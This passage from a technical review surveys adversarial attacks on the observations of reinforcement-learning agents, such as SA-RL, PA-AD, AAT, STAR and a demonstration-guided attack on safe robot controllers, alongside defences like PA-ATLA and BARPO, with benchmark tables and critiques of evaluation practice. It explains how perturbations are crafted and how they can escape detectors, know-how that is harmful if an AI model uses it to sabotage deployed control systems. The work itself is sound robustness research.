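| Ant, PA-ATLA | 5469 | 3694 | 2986 | 4326 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4487 | 2908 | 1042 | 3259 |
| Walker2d, ATLA | 3842 | 3663 | 1224 | 3178 |
| Walker2d, PA-ATLA | 4178 | 3450 | 2248 | 3563 |

The Ant agent trained with ATLA keeps 70 per cent of its natural reward under SA-RL, the attack it trained against, but only 4 per cent under PA-AD. It had learned to cope with the perturbations that SA-RL found, but PA-AD found others within the same budget. The PA-ATLA agent earns a reward of 2986 under PA-AD, and under SA-RL it does almost as well as the ATLA agent.

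PA-ATLA's advantage is therefore clear on Ant, but 2986 is only an upper limit on this agent's worst-case reward. The agent trained against PA-AD, and on Hopper, SA-RL lowered the PA-ATLA agent's reward more than PA-AD did. A thorough SA-RL search might also lower the Ant agent's reward below 2986.

In the walker results, SA-PPO has a higher average reward than ATLA (3259 compared with 3178) but a worse lowest reward (1042 compared with 1224). Its average is higher mainly because of random noise, under which the SA-PPO agent earns 4867 and the ATLA agent 3927. Without random noise, the averages are 2857 for SA-PPO and 2991 for ATLA. The ranking by average therefore depends on whether the evaluator includes an attack that no serious attacker would use. The lowest rewards don't depend on that choice, though the difference between them is within about two standard errors.

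PA-ATLA also needs less training to reach a given level of robustness under PA-AD. When Sun and colleagues cut training on Ant from 10 to 5 million steps, the PA-ATLA agent still earned a reward of 2403 under PA-AD, while the ATLA agent earned −18. On the walker, after 2 million steps instead of 5 million, the PA-ATLA agent earned 1072 and the ATLA agent 516. Much of this gap may again arise because only the PA-ATLA agent had trained against PA-AD. Under SA-RL, the gaps were smaller, with PA-ATLA earning 2685 to ATLA's 2208 on Ant, and 2332 to 2170 on the walker.

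### Robust agents in Atari games

The clearest success among the Atari defences is the SA-DQN agent in BankHeist. It scored 1237 without an attack and between 1233 and 1237 under six attacks with a budget of one grey level, including PA-AD. For more than 98 per cent of the agent's decisions, convex relaxation also proved that no permitted perturbation could change the action, so even a stronger adversary could exploit only the few remaining decisions.

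In RoadRunner, the same method could certify only about 47 per cent of decisions, and PA-AD modestly lowered the SA-DQN agent's reward, from 46,440 to 38,652. The certification and attack results therefore agree in these two games, although an uncertified decision is not necessarily vulnerable, because the relaxation may have given too wide a limit.

In RoadRunner, the RADIAL-DQN agent's reward fell to 1,366 under PA-AD at three grey levels, compared with 9,808 under the next strongest attack, MinBest. RADIAL training of A3C, a relative of A2C, produced a lower natural reward (30,854 instead of 39,102), but the agent still earned 29,768 under PA-AD at three grey levels. The agent with the lower natural reward is the better choice for a developer who expects attacks of that size.

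Simplified versions of the games made these defences easier to train. The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents observe one frame instead of four, and the SA-DQN agents choose from at most six moves instead of 18. Sun and colleagues point out that a real task may not allow these simplifications, and they tested PA-ATLA on the usual version of BankHeist.

| A2C agent in BankHeist | Natural reward | PA-AD, one grey level | PA-AD, three grey levels |
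|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1228 | 436 | 284 |
| Trained against MaxDiff | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| Trained against MinBest | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| SA-A2C | 1029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1076 | 862 | 757 |

SA-A2C uses the same kind of penalty as SA-PPO. With perturbations of one grey level, its result is too close to PA-ATLA's to rank them, but with three levels PA-ATLA is clearly ahead for these particular agents. Training against the one-step attacks also improved robustness but reduced natural reward more. In Atari, too, the stronger training adversary produced the better agent, but the test covered only one game.

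### Why the strongest adversary can be a poor teacher

In 2025, Li and colleagues asked why training for the worst case often produces agents that perform poorly without an attack. They trained PPO agents to maximise their reward under the strongest adversary, a method they called adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). On the walker, ARPO raised the lowest reward under six attacks from 336 to 1270 but cut the natural reward from 4662 to 2095. On Ant, the lowest reward rose from −3107 to 1648, while the natural reward fell from 5381 to 1709.

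Li and colleagues argue that the two goals need not conflict. In the tasks they study, no permitted perturbation makes a state look like one with a different best action, so the best policy without an attack can also be best under attack. This assumption fails in the three-state task, where the adversary can make states that require different actions look alike. It can probably hold only approximately for a walker, because the best torques change slightly with posture.

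They attribute the lost reward to training getting stuck. Policy-gradient methods change the network in small steps and stop where no small step helps. Under the strongest adversary, a slightly fragile policy can lose most of its reward, so very bad policies may lie between a cautious policy and a better one that is equally robust. In a task with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a robust policy with a low value. This shows how the problem can arise, but doesn't establish that it accounts for the whole loss on Ant.

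The LSTM agents trained with ATLA on Ant in 2021 had natural rewards above 5300, which suggests that the loss is avoidable. ATLA's adversary learns alongside the agent and makes only one update per turn, so the agent may rarely face anything close to the strongest attack. The LSTM may also have helped, and the two studies differ in other ways.

Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, deliberately uses a weaker adversary during training. The adversary perturbs observations to maximise the KL divergence, as MaxDiff does. BARPO trains the agent to earn a high reward under those perturbations, whereas SA-PPO penalises the change in behaviour itself. With this adversary alone, natural reward was about twice ARPO's on both the walker and Ant, and the lowest attacked reward was higher by 173 and 61 per cent respectively. The full version adds the ordinary PPO objective.

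ARPO was compared with SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR. WocaR estimates worst-case values and penalises the KL divergence, and it doesn't need a trained attacker. The table gives the lowest reward under the six attacks used to test ARPO, which include SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Training method | Walker2d, natural | Walker2d, lowest | Ant, natural | Ant, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4662 | 336 | 5381 | −3107 |
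| ARPO | 2095 | 1270 | 1709 | 1648 |
| SA-PPO | 4875 | 997 | 5367 | 2355 |
| RADIAL | 2531 | 426 | 4358 | 2364 |
| WocaR | 4226 | 1064 | 4069 | 1830 |
| BARPO | 4732 | 2699 | 5024 | 2825 |

BARPO has the highest worst-case reward on both tasks and loses little natural reward. WocaR improves on undefended PPO but scores well below BARPO. On the walker, even ARPO has a higher worst-case reward than SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR, although its natural reward is less than half of SA-PPO's.

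This comparison includes neither ATLA nor PA-ATLA, and their older figures are not directly comparable. PA-ATLA's reward of 2986 on Ant is higher than BARPO's 2825, but the tests used different agents and different searches for adversaries. Such differences can have a large effect. With the same budget on Ant, PA-AD reduced the SA-PPO agent's reward to −1296 in Sun and colleagues' tests but only to 2355 in those of Li and colleagues. One of the agents may have been much more robust than the other, or one of the searches much weaker.

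### Adjusting the attack to the situation

An agent can tolerate larger perturbations in some states than in others. A robot in the middle of a room can cope with perturbed sensor readings that would make it fall from a narrow bridge. If the adversary uses its full perturbation budget on the bridge during training, the agent may never get across and learn what to do on the other side. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore varies the size of the perturbation from state to state.

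The developer picks a fraction $\alpha$, and the agent must still be able to get a return under attack of at least the worst-case return plus $\alpha$ times the gap between the worst-case and unattacked returns. If the expected return from a situation is 5,000 without an attack and 1,000 under the strongest one, $\alpha = 0.6$ sets the minimum at $1{,}000 + 0.6 \times 4{,}000 = 3{,}400$. A learned critic estimates the return for each of 40 perturbation sizes. The training program finds the largest size that meets the condition, then draws a size at random around it, so some perturbations are larger than that limit. An existing gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation.

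The experiments fine-tuned a trained HalfCheetah agent for 30 million steps, with three random seeds. Setting $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best results, and values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ did better than one trained with perturbations of random size, both without an attack and at every attack size tested. Agents trained with perturbations of a single fixed size were robust mainly at that size.

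The main tests used a one-step gradient attack, related to MinQ, that lowers the critic's value for the agent's action within l2-norm budgets. The results support varying the size of perturbations during training, but they don't show how the agent would perform under SA-RL or PA-AD.

### Reasoning about the true state after training

All of these defences try to build robustness into a policy network. An alternative is to let the agent work out, at each decision, which true states are possible. Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng proposed this under the name belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. The agent keeps a set $M$ of states that fit its past observations and actions, and chooses

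$$a = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a)$$

For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value over the possible states, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest.

The set of possible states can shrink quickly. Suppose an agent in a row of cells knows that it is in cell 1 or 2. After it moves one cell to the right, it must be in cell 2 or 3. If it then receives a report of cell 4, and reports can be wrong by at most one cell, it must be in cell 3. Tracking the set is thus a direct way to use memory in a partially observed task.

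The method also uses the worst-case rule in training, when it computes the target for each Q-value. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked which of the two uses protects the agent. They trained a second agent, PB-GT, that uses the worst-case rule to collect data under attack but updates its Q-values with the ordinary target. They then tested each agent's Q-values twice, choosing actions once with the worst-case rule and once with the ordinary rule of taking the highest Q-value.

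The tests used a gridworld (with 500 random seeds), a continuous version of it, and CartPole. The attackers were DQN agents trained against a fixed defender, much as in SA-RL, and some attackers on the first gridworld could also observe the defender's set of possible states. On all three tasks, most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule to choose actions at test time. Training with worst-case targets added a smaller gain on the first gridworld and no measurable gain on the continuous one. With the ordinary rule, PB-GT did about as well under attack as standard Q-learning.

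Training on data collected under attack was therefore not enough to protect the agent. This is probably because PB-GT updates its Q-values from the true states. Those values can be accurate for the true states and still lead to a bad action when the agent looks up a false one. ATLA's agent instead learns from the perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues found that using true states made its training less effective, which fits this explanation.

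The worst-case rule has its own drawbacks. The agent has to update and search the set of possible states at every decision, and Venkatesh and colleagues used the true dynamics to keep the set accurate in the two continuous tasks. In the first gridworld, the agent was also too cautious when there was no attacker, because the set rarely shrank to a single state.

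## Why later papers use these attacks as baselines, and what they leave out

Researchers who propose a defence need to test it with an attack that others already accept as strong. For the MuJoCo robots, that attack is often SA-RL, PA-AD or both, but the effort put into these tests varies widely. In 2026, Andam and colleagues trained 1,896 adversaries of the two kinds against each victim. In 2025, Li and colleagues ran both attacks with the original budgets on one representative agent per training method. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) used SA-RL and compared two algorithms for training its adversary. The names can also be misleading, since the baseline called PA-AD in *CIVA* (2026) is essentially SA-RL.

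Papers on image tasks sometimes use PA-AD as a baseline without SA-RL. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called AAT and compared it with PA-AD but not with SA-RL. Its Atari tests cover six games and four victims per game, trained with DQN, A3C, PPO and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO). The table shows some of its results on Pong, averaged over ten runs. In the rows marked "stand-in", the attacker had no access to the victim and computed its perturbations on a different agent. The defended agents used a penalty based on the SA-MDP theory.

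| Pong victim | Natural reward | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, full access | 19.8 | −20.3 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| PPO, full access | 21.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 | −19.9 |
| DQN, stand-in | 19.8 | 18.4 | −10.3 | −18.3 |
| PPO, stand-in | 21.0 | 20.3 | −15.7 | −19.0 |
| DQN, defended | 18.9 | 17.4 | −1.4 | −8.2 |
| PPO, defended | 20.2 | 20.0 | 1.3 | −3.2 |

With full access to undefended victims, FGSM did more damage than PA-AD in 14 of the 24 combinations of game and victim. Sun et al. had found in 2021 that PA-AD beat every one-step attack in all 13 combinations they tried. He et al. attribute PA-AD's weakness to its failure to account for earlier perturbations, but FGSM doesn't account for them either.

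A poorly trained director is a more likely cause. PA-AD lowered the PPO agent's reward to −15.7 through a stand-in but only to −10.1 with full access, although an attacker with full access could have used the same perturbations. The paper's experimental setup gives AAT's settings but does not describe how PA-AD was tuned. Poor tuning is a recurring problem with baselines, since researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than the one they hope to beat.

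### Testing the reasons for their status

Much of the reason later papers use SA-RL and PA-AD as baselines is theoretical. The exact solution to each attack's objective is the optimal adversary. One-step attacks such as MaxDiff lack this guarantee, so when they fail, the objective may be at fault and more computation won't necessarily help. If SA-RL fails, the evaluator can attribute the failure to training and train the adversary again.

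Training an attacker can fall well short of the exact solution, even on tiny tasks. Venkatesh and colleagues trained three attackers, much as in SA-RL, against standard Q-learning on a grid of 25 cells. They tested each attacker on 500 defenders, and the three averages had a standard deviation of about 158 points. Because a single attacker was a poor measure, they took each defender's lowest reward across 21 learned attackers and a test without an attack. For the agents without memory, they could also have computed the exact worst case by working backwards through the 1,000 steps of an episode.

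The measured gains over one-step attacks are a stronger argument for using the learned attacks as baselines, at least on MuJoCo. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the better of SA-RL and PA-AD lowered reward more than any one-step attack on 17 of the 20 agents. The median difference across all 20 was about 1,100 points of reward. Without the learned attacks, some agents would have looked almost invulnerable. For example, the walker trained with BARPO had a natural reward of 4732 and kept 4646 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest one-step attack against it, but PA-AD lowered its reward to 2699.

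The Pong results also suggest that learned attacks matter most when the victim has a defence. He and colleagues tested 12 defended agents, four for each of three defences. All of them still scored at least 16 under FGSM, but PA-AD reduced every score to below 2. The same PA-AD attack was weaker than FGSM against many undefended agents.

Comparing a learned attack with a single weak alternative can exaggerate the benefit of planning ahead. In experiments by Venkatesh and colleagues on a continuous version of the grid, the standard agent scored 4.1 both without an attack and under ten steps of PGD with the MinBest objective. A trained DQN attacker reduced the agent's score to −18.1, but a random search reduced it slightly further, to −20.8. At each step, the search tried 32 observations and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest Q-value, which makes it a form of MinQ. PGD changed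 the agent's preferred action in 28 per cent of the states the agent visited, so PGD failed mainly because those changes did little harm.

Public code clearly adds to the popularity of these attacks, though it is a less scientific reason. He and colleagues left two recent attacks out of their comparison because they had no open-source implementation. Zhang and colleagues released code for SA-RL, and their budgets for the four MuJoCo tasks have become a convention, so later papers can reproduce the test without justifying new budgets.

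Papers that use the same budget may still attack different agents. The undefended HalfCheetah agent had a natural reward of 7117 in 2021, while the corresponding agent trained by Li and colleagues had 5048. If an attacked reward were copied from one paper's table into another's, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the attack and how much from the agent. On Atari, the budgets differ too. The limit used by He and colleagues is a Euclidean length of 1.5 for the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could use this budget to change every pixel by about 2.3 grey levels or to turn two black pixels white.

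The two attacks also make a convenient pair for an evaluation because PA-AD needs the victim's network and SA-RL does not. But "black-box" attacks differ in how much access they need. SA-RL still has to run the victim millions of times, which an attacker with only a stand-in agent may be unable to do.

Sun and colleagues had suggested using PA-AD through a stand-in but left the test to others. In the Pong experiment by He and colleagues, it worked much better than FGSM. It was less effective in Breakout, where it cut the DQN agent's score from 356 to 98, compared with 118 under FGSM. Their Qbert results don't show how well the approach works in general. For every attack and victim in that game, the average score is identical to two decimal places with and without access to the victim, so someone almost certainly copied the figures from one test to the other. Most of the figures for Seaquest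 and Space Invaders have the same problem.

### Newer attacks under the same rules

Three recent attacks keep the basic set-up, in which the victim is fixed and the attacker changes only the victim's observations, within a norm limit. Two of the papers introducing them report more damage than "state-of-the-art" attacks cause, but do not test SA-RL or PA-AD.

DAPGD is an attack based on the Bhattacharyya distance. With a budget of 0.1 and up to 100 gradient steps per observation, its average reduction in reward on the three driving tasks was 18.67 per cent larger than the best rival's. Duan and colleagues, who developed it, report an advantage of 25.38 per cent on agents that had trained against PGD.

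Most of the first figure comes from the button-pressing task, where DAPGD's reduction was 44.7 per cent larger than the best rival's. It was only 6.5 per cent larger on reaching a goal and 4.8 per cent larger on driving in a circle. On the goal task, the agent earned 26.0 without an attack, 20.3 under the best rival and 20.0 under DAPGD, so it kept more than three quarters of its reward even under DAPGD. The best rival on all three tasks was a version of PGD that maximises the KL divergence, much like MaxDiff. In 2021, PA-AD reduced the reward of all four MuJoCo robots far more than MaxDiff did, so the missing comparison could easily change the conclusion about how fragile these driving agents are.

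STAR does plan ahead. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to decide how strongly to perturb each reading, while a gradient determines the direction. The perturbation is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,M_{\mathrm{soft}}(s)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J), \qquad M_{\mathrm{soft}}(s) = \beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))$$

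Here $J$ measures how far the victim's action has moved from its original choice, and $M(s)$ marks each reading as critical (1) or not (0). If $\beta$ is 0.75 and the budget is 0.1, a critical reading changes by 0.075 and any other by 0.025. Reinforcement learning trains the network to reduce the victim's total reward. The objective also contains entropy terms meant to make the victim visit a wider range of states.

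PA-AD's director sets where to push the victim's action, and the actor usually applies the full budget. STAR's network instead sets how much to change each reading, while the gradient is always meant to move the victim away from its original action. The gradient therefore isn't designed to make the victim more likely to take its preferred action, as the optimal adversary first does in the two-step task used earlier to compare the one-step attacks. Doing so leads the victim into a more vulnerable state.

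Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker can change every reading by the full budget at once, and changing one reading less does not let it change another more. A smaller change is useful only if the full change would do less damage or be easier to notice.

The tests of STAR used two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, each with 34 observed values and 12 joints. The baselines were random noise and eight gradient attacks, and did not include SA-RL or PA-AD. STAR lowered Aliengo's average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, compared with 0.674 for the best baseline. It lowered ANYmal's from 1.141 to 0.714, compared with 0.782 for the best baseline. With 20 episodes per result, the gap between STAR and the best baseline is about two standard errors for Aliengo and four for ANYmal.

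The paper gives ANYmal's loss as 45.4 per cent, but it divides the loss by Aliengo's natural reward instead of ANYmal's. The correct figure is 37.4 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for the best competing method.

A more serious problem is that STAR's theory doesn't support its design, so the case for STAR rests entirely on its experiments. Zhang, Duan and colleagues base the design on a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Both conditions contain the sum, over all actions, of the changes in the victim's action probabilities. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after an attack. The necessary condition therefore holds for every attack, and the sufficient one holds only for attacks that leave the victim's behaviour unchanged.

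AAT, the third attack, learns from recordings of other attacks. He et al. collected 40,000 episodes in which FGSM, random noise and three other methods perturbed an agent's observations. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to produce the next perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations. The transformer processes the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately and combines the results. Its loss is the squared difference between the victim's action and the action the attacker wants, plus the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

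Copying recorded attacks would also copy their failures, so AAT estimates how much more harmful each perturbation was than would be expected in its situation. It then compresses this advantage $A$ to keep errors in the estimate from dominating:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.5 and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. This requires a single pass through the network and takes about 1.6 milliseconds per Pong observation, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for FGSM in the same tests.

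The tests covered Atari games, simulated robots and a football simulator. The paper reports an overall advantage of about 3 per cent for AAT over earlier attacks that use future rewards. With full access to undefended Atari victims, AAT did more damage than PA-AD in 22 of 24 cases. It also did more damage to 10 of the 12 defended Pong agents, while PA-AD did more to two A3C agents. These results don't show that AAT would beat a well-trained PA-AD adversary, because PA-AD did so poorly compared with FGSM.

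He et al. attribute AAT's success to its use of history. In theory, though, an optimal adversary for a memoryless victim needs only the current state. The Atari victims choose each action from the current stack of four frames, and the attacker can perturb the whole stack at every step. A record of earlier perturbations may make training easier, but it can't lower the worst-case reward of such a victim. AAT also depends on recordings of effective attacks. When the recorded attacks had reduced the victims' reward by less than half, AAT lowered the Seaquest DQN agent's score only from 2,385 to 2,326.

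### An attack built from demonstrations

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* assumes much less access than SA-RL does. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing the task safely and a copy of the task environment for training its own agent, but no access to the victim before the attack.

The attacker's aim also differs. The victims are trained to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, and the attacker tries to raise that cost. For example, a simulated car incurs a cost for every step it drives too fast.

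The attacker first trains its own agent, called the surrogate, and compares the states it visits with those in the recordings. A scoring network $\hat{c}$ learns to give recorded states a score of −1 and the surrogate's states a score of +1. The surrogate then learns to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and the attacker updates the scoring network again. A third network, $f$, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. At each step of the attack, 25 steps of PGD look for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

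$$\hat{c}\big(f(o, \pi_{\mathrm{s}}(o+\delta))\big)$$

where $o$ is the current observation and $\pi_{\mathrm{s}}$ is the surrogate's policy. The perturbation enters only through the surrogate, because a false reading changes the agent's action and not the physical state. The attacker then gives the perturbed observation to the real victim and relies on it to react as the surrogate would.

The scoring network is never told which states are safe or unsafe, so it may only learn to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. To test this, the researchers shuffled its training labels, which mark states as recorded or surrogate, and measured the attack's effect using the victim's own gradients. The average safety cost fell on all four tasks, including from 267 to 84 on a drone task. The distinction between the two kinds of state therefore contributed to the attack, even if it is an imperfect measure of danger.

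On five simulated tasks with three budgets each, the full attack caused higher safety costs than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 cases. In seven of them, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own reward and cost estimates. Recordings from another safe controller for the same task typically led to about as much cost as the victim's own recordings, with a median ratio of 1.03 across 11 pairs of controllers.

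In another test of the attack, a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random perturbations and all 20 without an attack. The attacker changed the encoded camera image and speed readings inside the robot's software, so the test does not show that someone could produce the same effect by placing objects in front of the camera.

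The comparison includes neither SA-RL nor PA-AD, which makes sense for the tests without access to the victim. With access, SA-RL could be given the safety cost as its reward, as Russo and Proutiere's more general formulation allows. Evaluators should consider doing this whenever a victim can become less safe without losing much reward. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the attack with the largest budget lowered the victim's average reward by only 4 per cent, from 256.5 to 246.7, but raised the average speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93. An attack trained only to reduce reward might never find this failure.

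### Perturbations too small to store

Sun and colleagues attacked undefended DQN agents in Atari with budgets of 0.0002 to 0.001, all below half a grey level. Rounding pixels to the nearest grey level between the attacker and the network would therefore remove these perturbations completely.

The results are still a valid measure of the network's sensitivity, but they are poor evidence of what an attacker could do by hacking a camera or altering an image file. Tests that change pixels by one or more whole grey levels are more convincing for those cases. At one grey level, PA-AD still cut the undefended BankHeist agent's reward by about two thirds.

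A one-step FGSM attack with a budget of exactly one level moves each pixel up or down by that amount, so the result can be stored as an image. PGD can end between two levels, so the evaluator should round its result before showing it to the victim. Any rounding or filtering in the real system should be part of the victim during the attack. In experiments by He and colleagues, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, raised the Pong DQN agent's score under PA-AD from −21 to 9.4. An adversary trained against the agent and the filter together might do more damage.

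### What the attacker sees and how fast it can act

The adversary in SA-RL and PA-AD sees the true state at every step, which few real intruders could do. This assumption is conservative for a worst-case estimate, because an optimal adversary with full information can ignore the extra information and so does at least as much damage as one with less.

If the victim has memory, an attacker may need to see more than the true state to find the strongest attack. Venkatesh and colleagues equipped an agent with a set of possible states. On the small grid, it averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true state, and −435 against attackers that also saw this set. The agent was so cautious that it averaged −687 without any attack, so both groups of attackers could have done more damage by always reporting the true state. Attackers that see only the true state, as is usual, can therefore make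 such an agent look much more robust than it is.

Another unrealistic freedom is that the adversary can choose a completely new perturbation at every step. A knee reading could be 0.05 too high at one moment and 0.05 too low at the next, while a miscalibrated sensor would drift more slowly. Temporally coupled perturbations add a limit on the change from one step to the next. If $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, the extra rule can take the form

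$$\|\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}\|_{\infty} \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

With a budget of 0.05 and $\bar{\epsilon} = 0.02$, the knee reading needs five steps to move from one extreme to the other.

SA-RL can handle this rule with a small change. The adversary has to receive its previous perturbation along with the true state, because both determine what it may do next. The problem is then an ordinary MDP again. On the walker, this change raises the number of inputs from 17 to 34.

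If perturbations were coupled across time steps, however, PA-AD would lose part of its theoretical support. Its optimality proof assumes that the attacker can choose the perturbation for each state separately, so it never needs to use less than the largest shift in a given direction. With coupling, a large shift now may prevent a more harmful one in the opposite direction two steps later, so the director would have to control the size of the shift as well as its direction.

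Temporal coupling limits how much a perturbation can change between steps. This only narrows the attacker's choices, so the worst-case reward without coupling is a lower bound on the worst-case reward with it. An evaluator concerned only with slow sensor drift can therefore treat the standard test as conservative. But a defence that works well against rapidly changing perturbations may not be the best one against drift. An agent could average out rapid changes over several steps, but averaging would not remove a steady error.

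### Whether the victim would notice

A sequence of observations can look implausible even when the perturbation at each step is small. In the Atari experiments, each observation contains four frames, so the same frame appears in four successive observations. The attacker perturbs all four frames at each step and may perturb the same frame differently each time. A victim that stored its frames could detect the attack by comparing the copies, without any machine learning. An attacker who altered only the newest frame would keep the copies consistent, but its earlier perturbations would remain in the stack, and it would have to account for them when choosing the next one.

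He and colleagues tested two detectors on 1,000 perturbed observations per attack. In Pong, one detector recognised 83 per cent of FGSM's perturbations, 52 per cent of PA-AD's and 45 per cent of AAT's. The other recognised 77, 64 and 35 per cent. These rates don't count false alarms on unperturbed images, which determine whether a detector is usable. A detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise dozens of alarms in a game with thousands of frames, even without an attack.

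SA-RL and PA-AD are not designed to avoid detection, but an evaluator could subtract a penalty from the adversary's reward whenever a detector raises an alarm. Illusory attacks must meet a stricter condition: the victim's observations and actions must have the same distribution, exactly or approximately, as in an episode without an attack. Suppose a target appears on the left or right with equal probability, and the attacker reports it on the wrong side throughout the episode. The agent goes the wrong way, but the reports have the same distribution as they would without the attack. No statistical test on the reports could therefore reveal the attack, though an observer who could see the real target would notice it.

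This example also breaks the usual norm limit, because moving a target across an image changes some pixels a lot. An attack can have a small norm without producing a plausible sequence of observations, or the reverse. Detection matters less if the first few harmful actions can make a robot fall, or if the victim has no safe way to respond to an alarm.

### Harmful changes outside the norm limit

A small norm is a convenient definition of a small change, but it excludes many realistic changes. Brightening an image can change every pixel by more than the Atari budgets allow, and a person would still recognise the scene immediately. Korkmaz has tested Atari agents with such changes, including altered brightness and contrast, blur and slight rotation. These changes do not depend on the victim's policy, so the attacker needs neither its gradients nor any training against it.

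*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to produce realistic observations with a different meaning, such as a car appearing in another lane. Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their claims because the changes lie outside the box that their defence assumes. Reports on other defences would be clearer if they stated the same limit.

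The SA-MDP theory does not require a norm. The perturbation set $B(s)$ can contain any observations the evaluator considers possible, such as all versions of an image within a certain range of brightness, contrast and rotation. SA-RL might even be easier to use with such a set than with a norm bound, because the adversary would output three numbers per image instead of 28,224. That would remove the main obstacle to training it on Atari. The difficult part is choosing a set that includes the changes the agent will meet, and a robustness result would still apply only to that set.

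SA-RL and PA-AD also use one perturbation budget for all states. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* instead varies the size of the perturbation, so that the attack preserves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the value without an attack and the value under the strongest one. The choice of $\alpha$ can change which behaviour looks better. Suppose one route is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, while a safer route is worth 8 and 4. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack can lower the first route's value to 6 and the second's to 6.4, so the safer route is better. At $\alpha = 0.7$, these limits are 7 and 6.8, so the riskier route is better.

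This rule is useful for training because it keeps the task solvable. It is less suitable for measuring worst-case reward, since it rules out the most destructive attacks by definition. A real sensor fault doesn't shrink when the robot reaches a narrow bridge, so the final test needs a budget based on the faults or intrusions that could affect the sensor.
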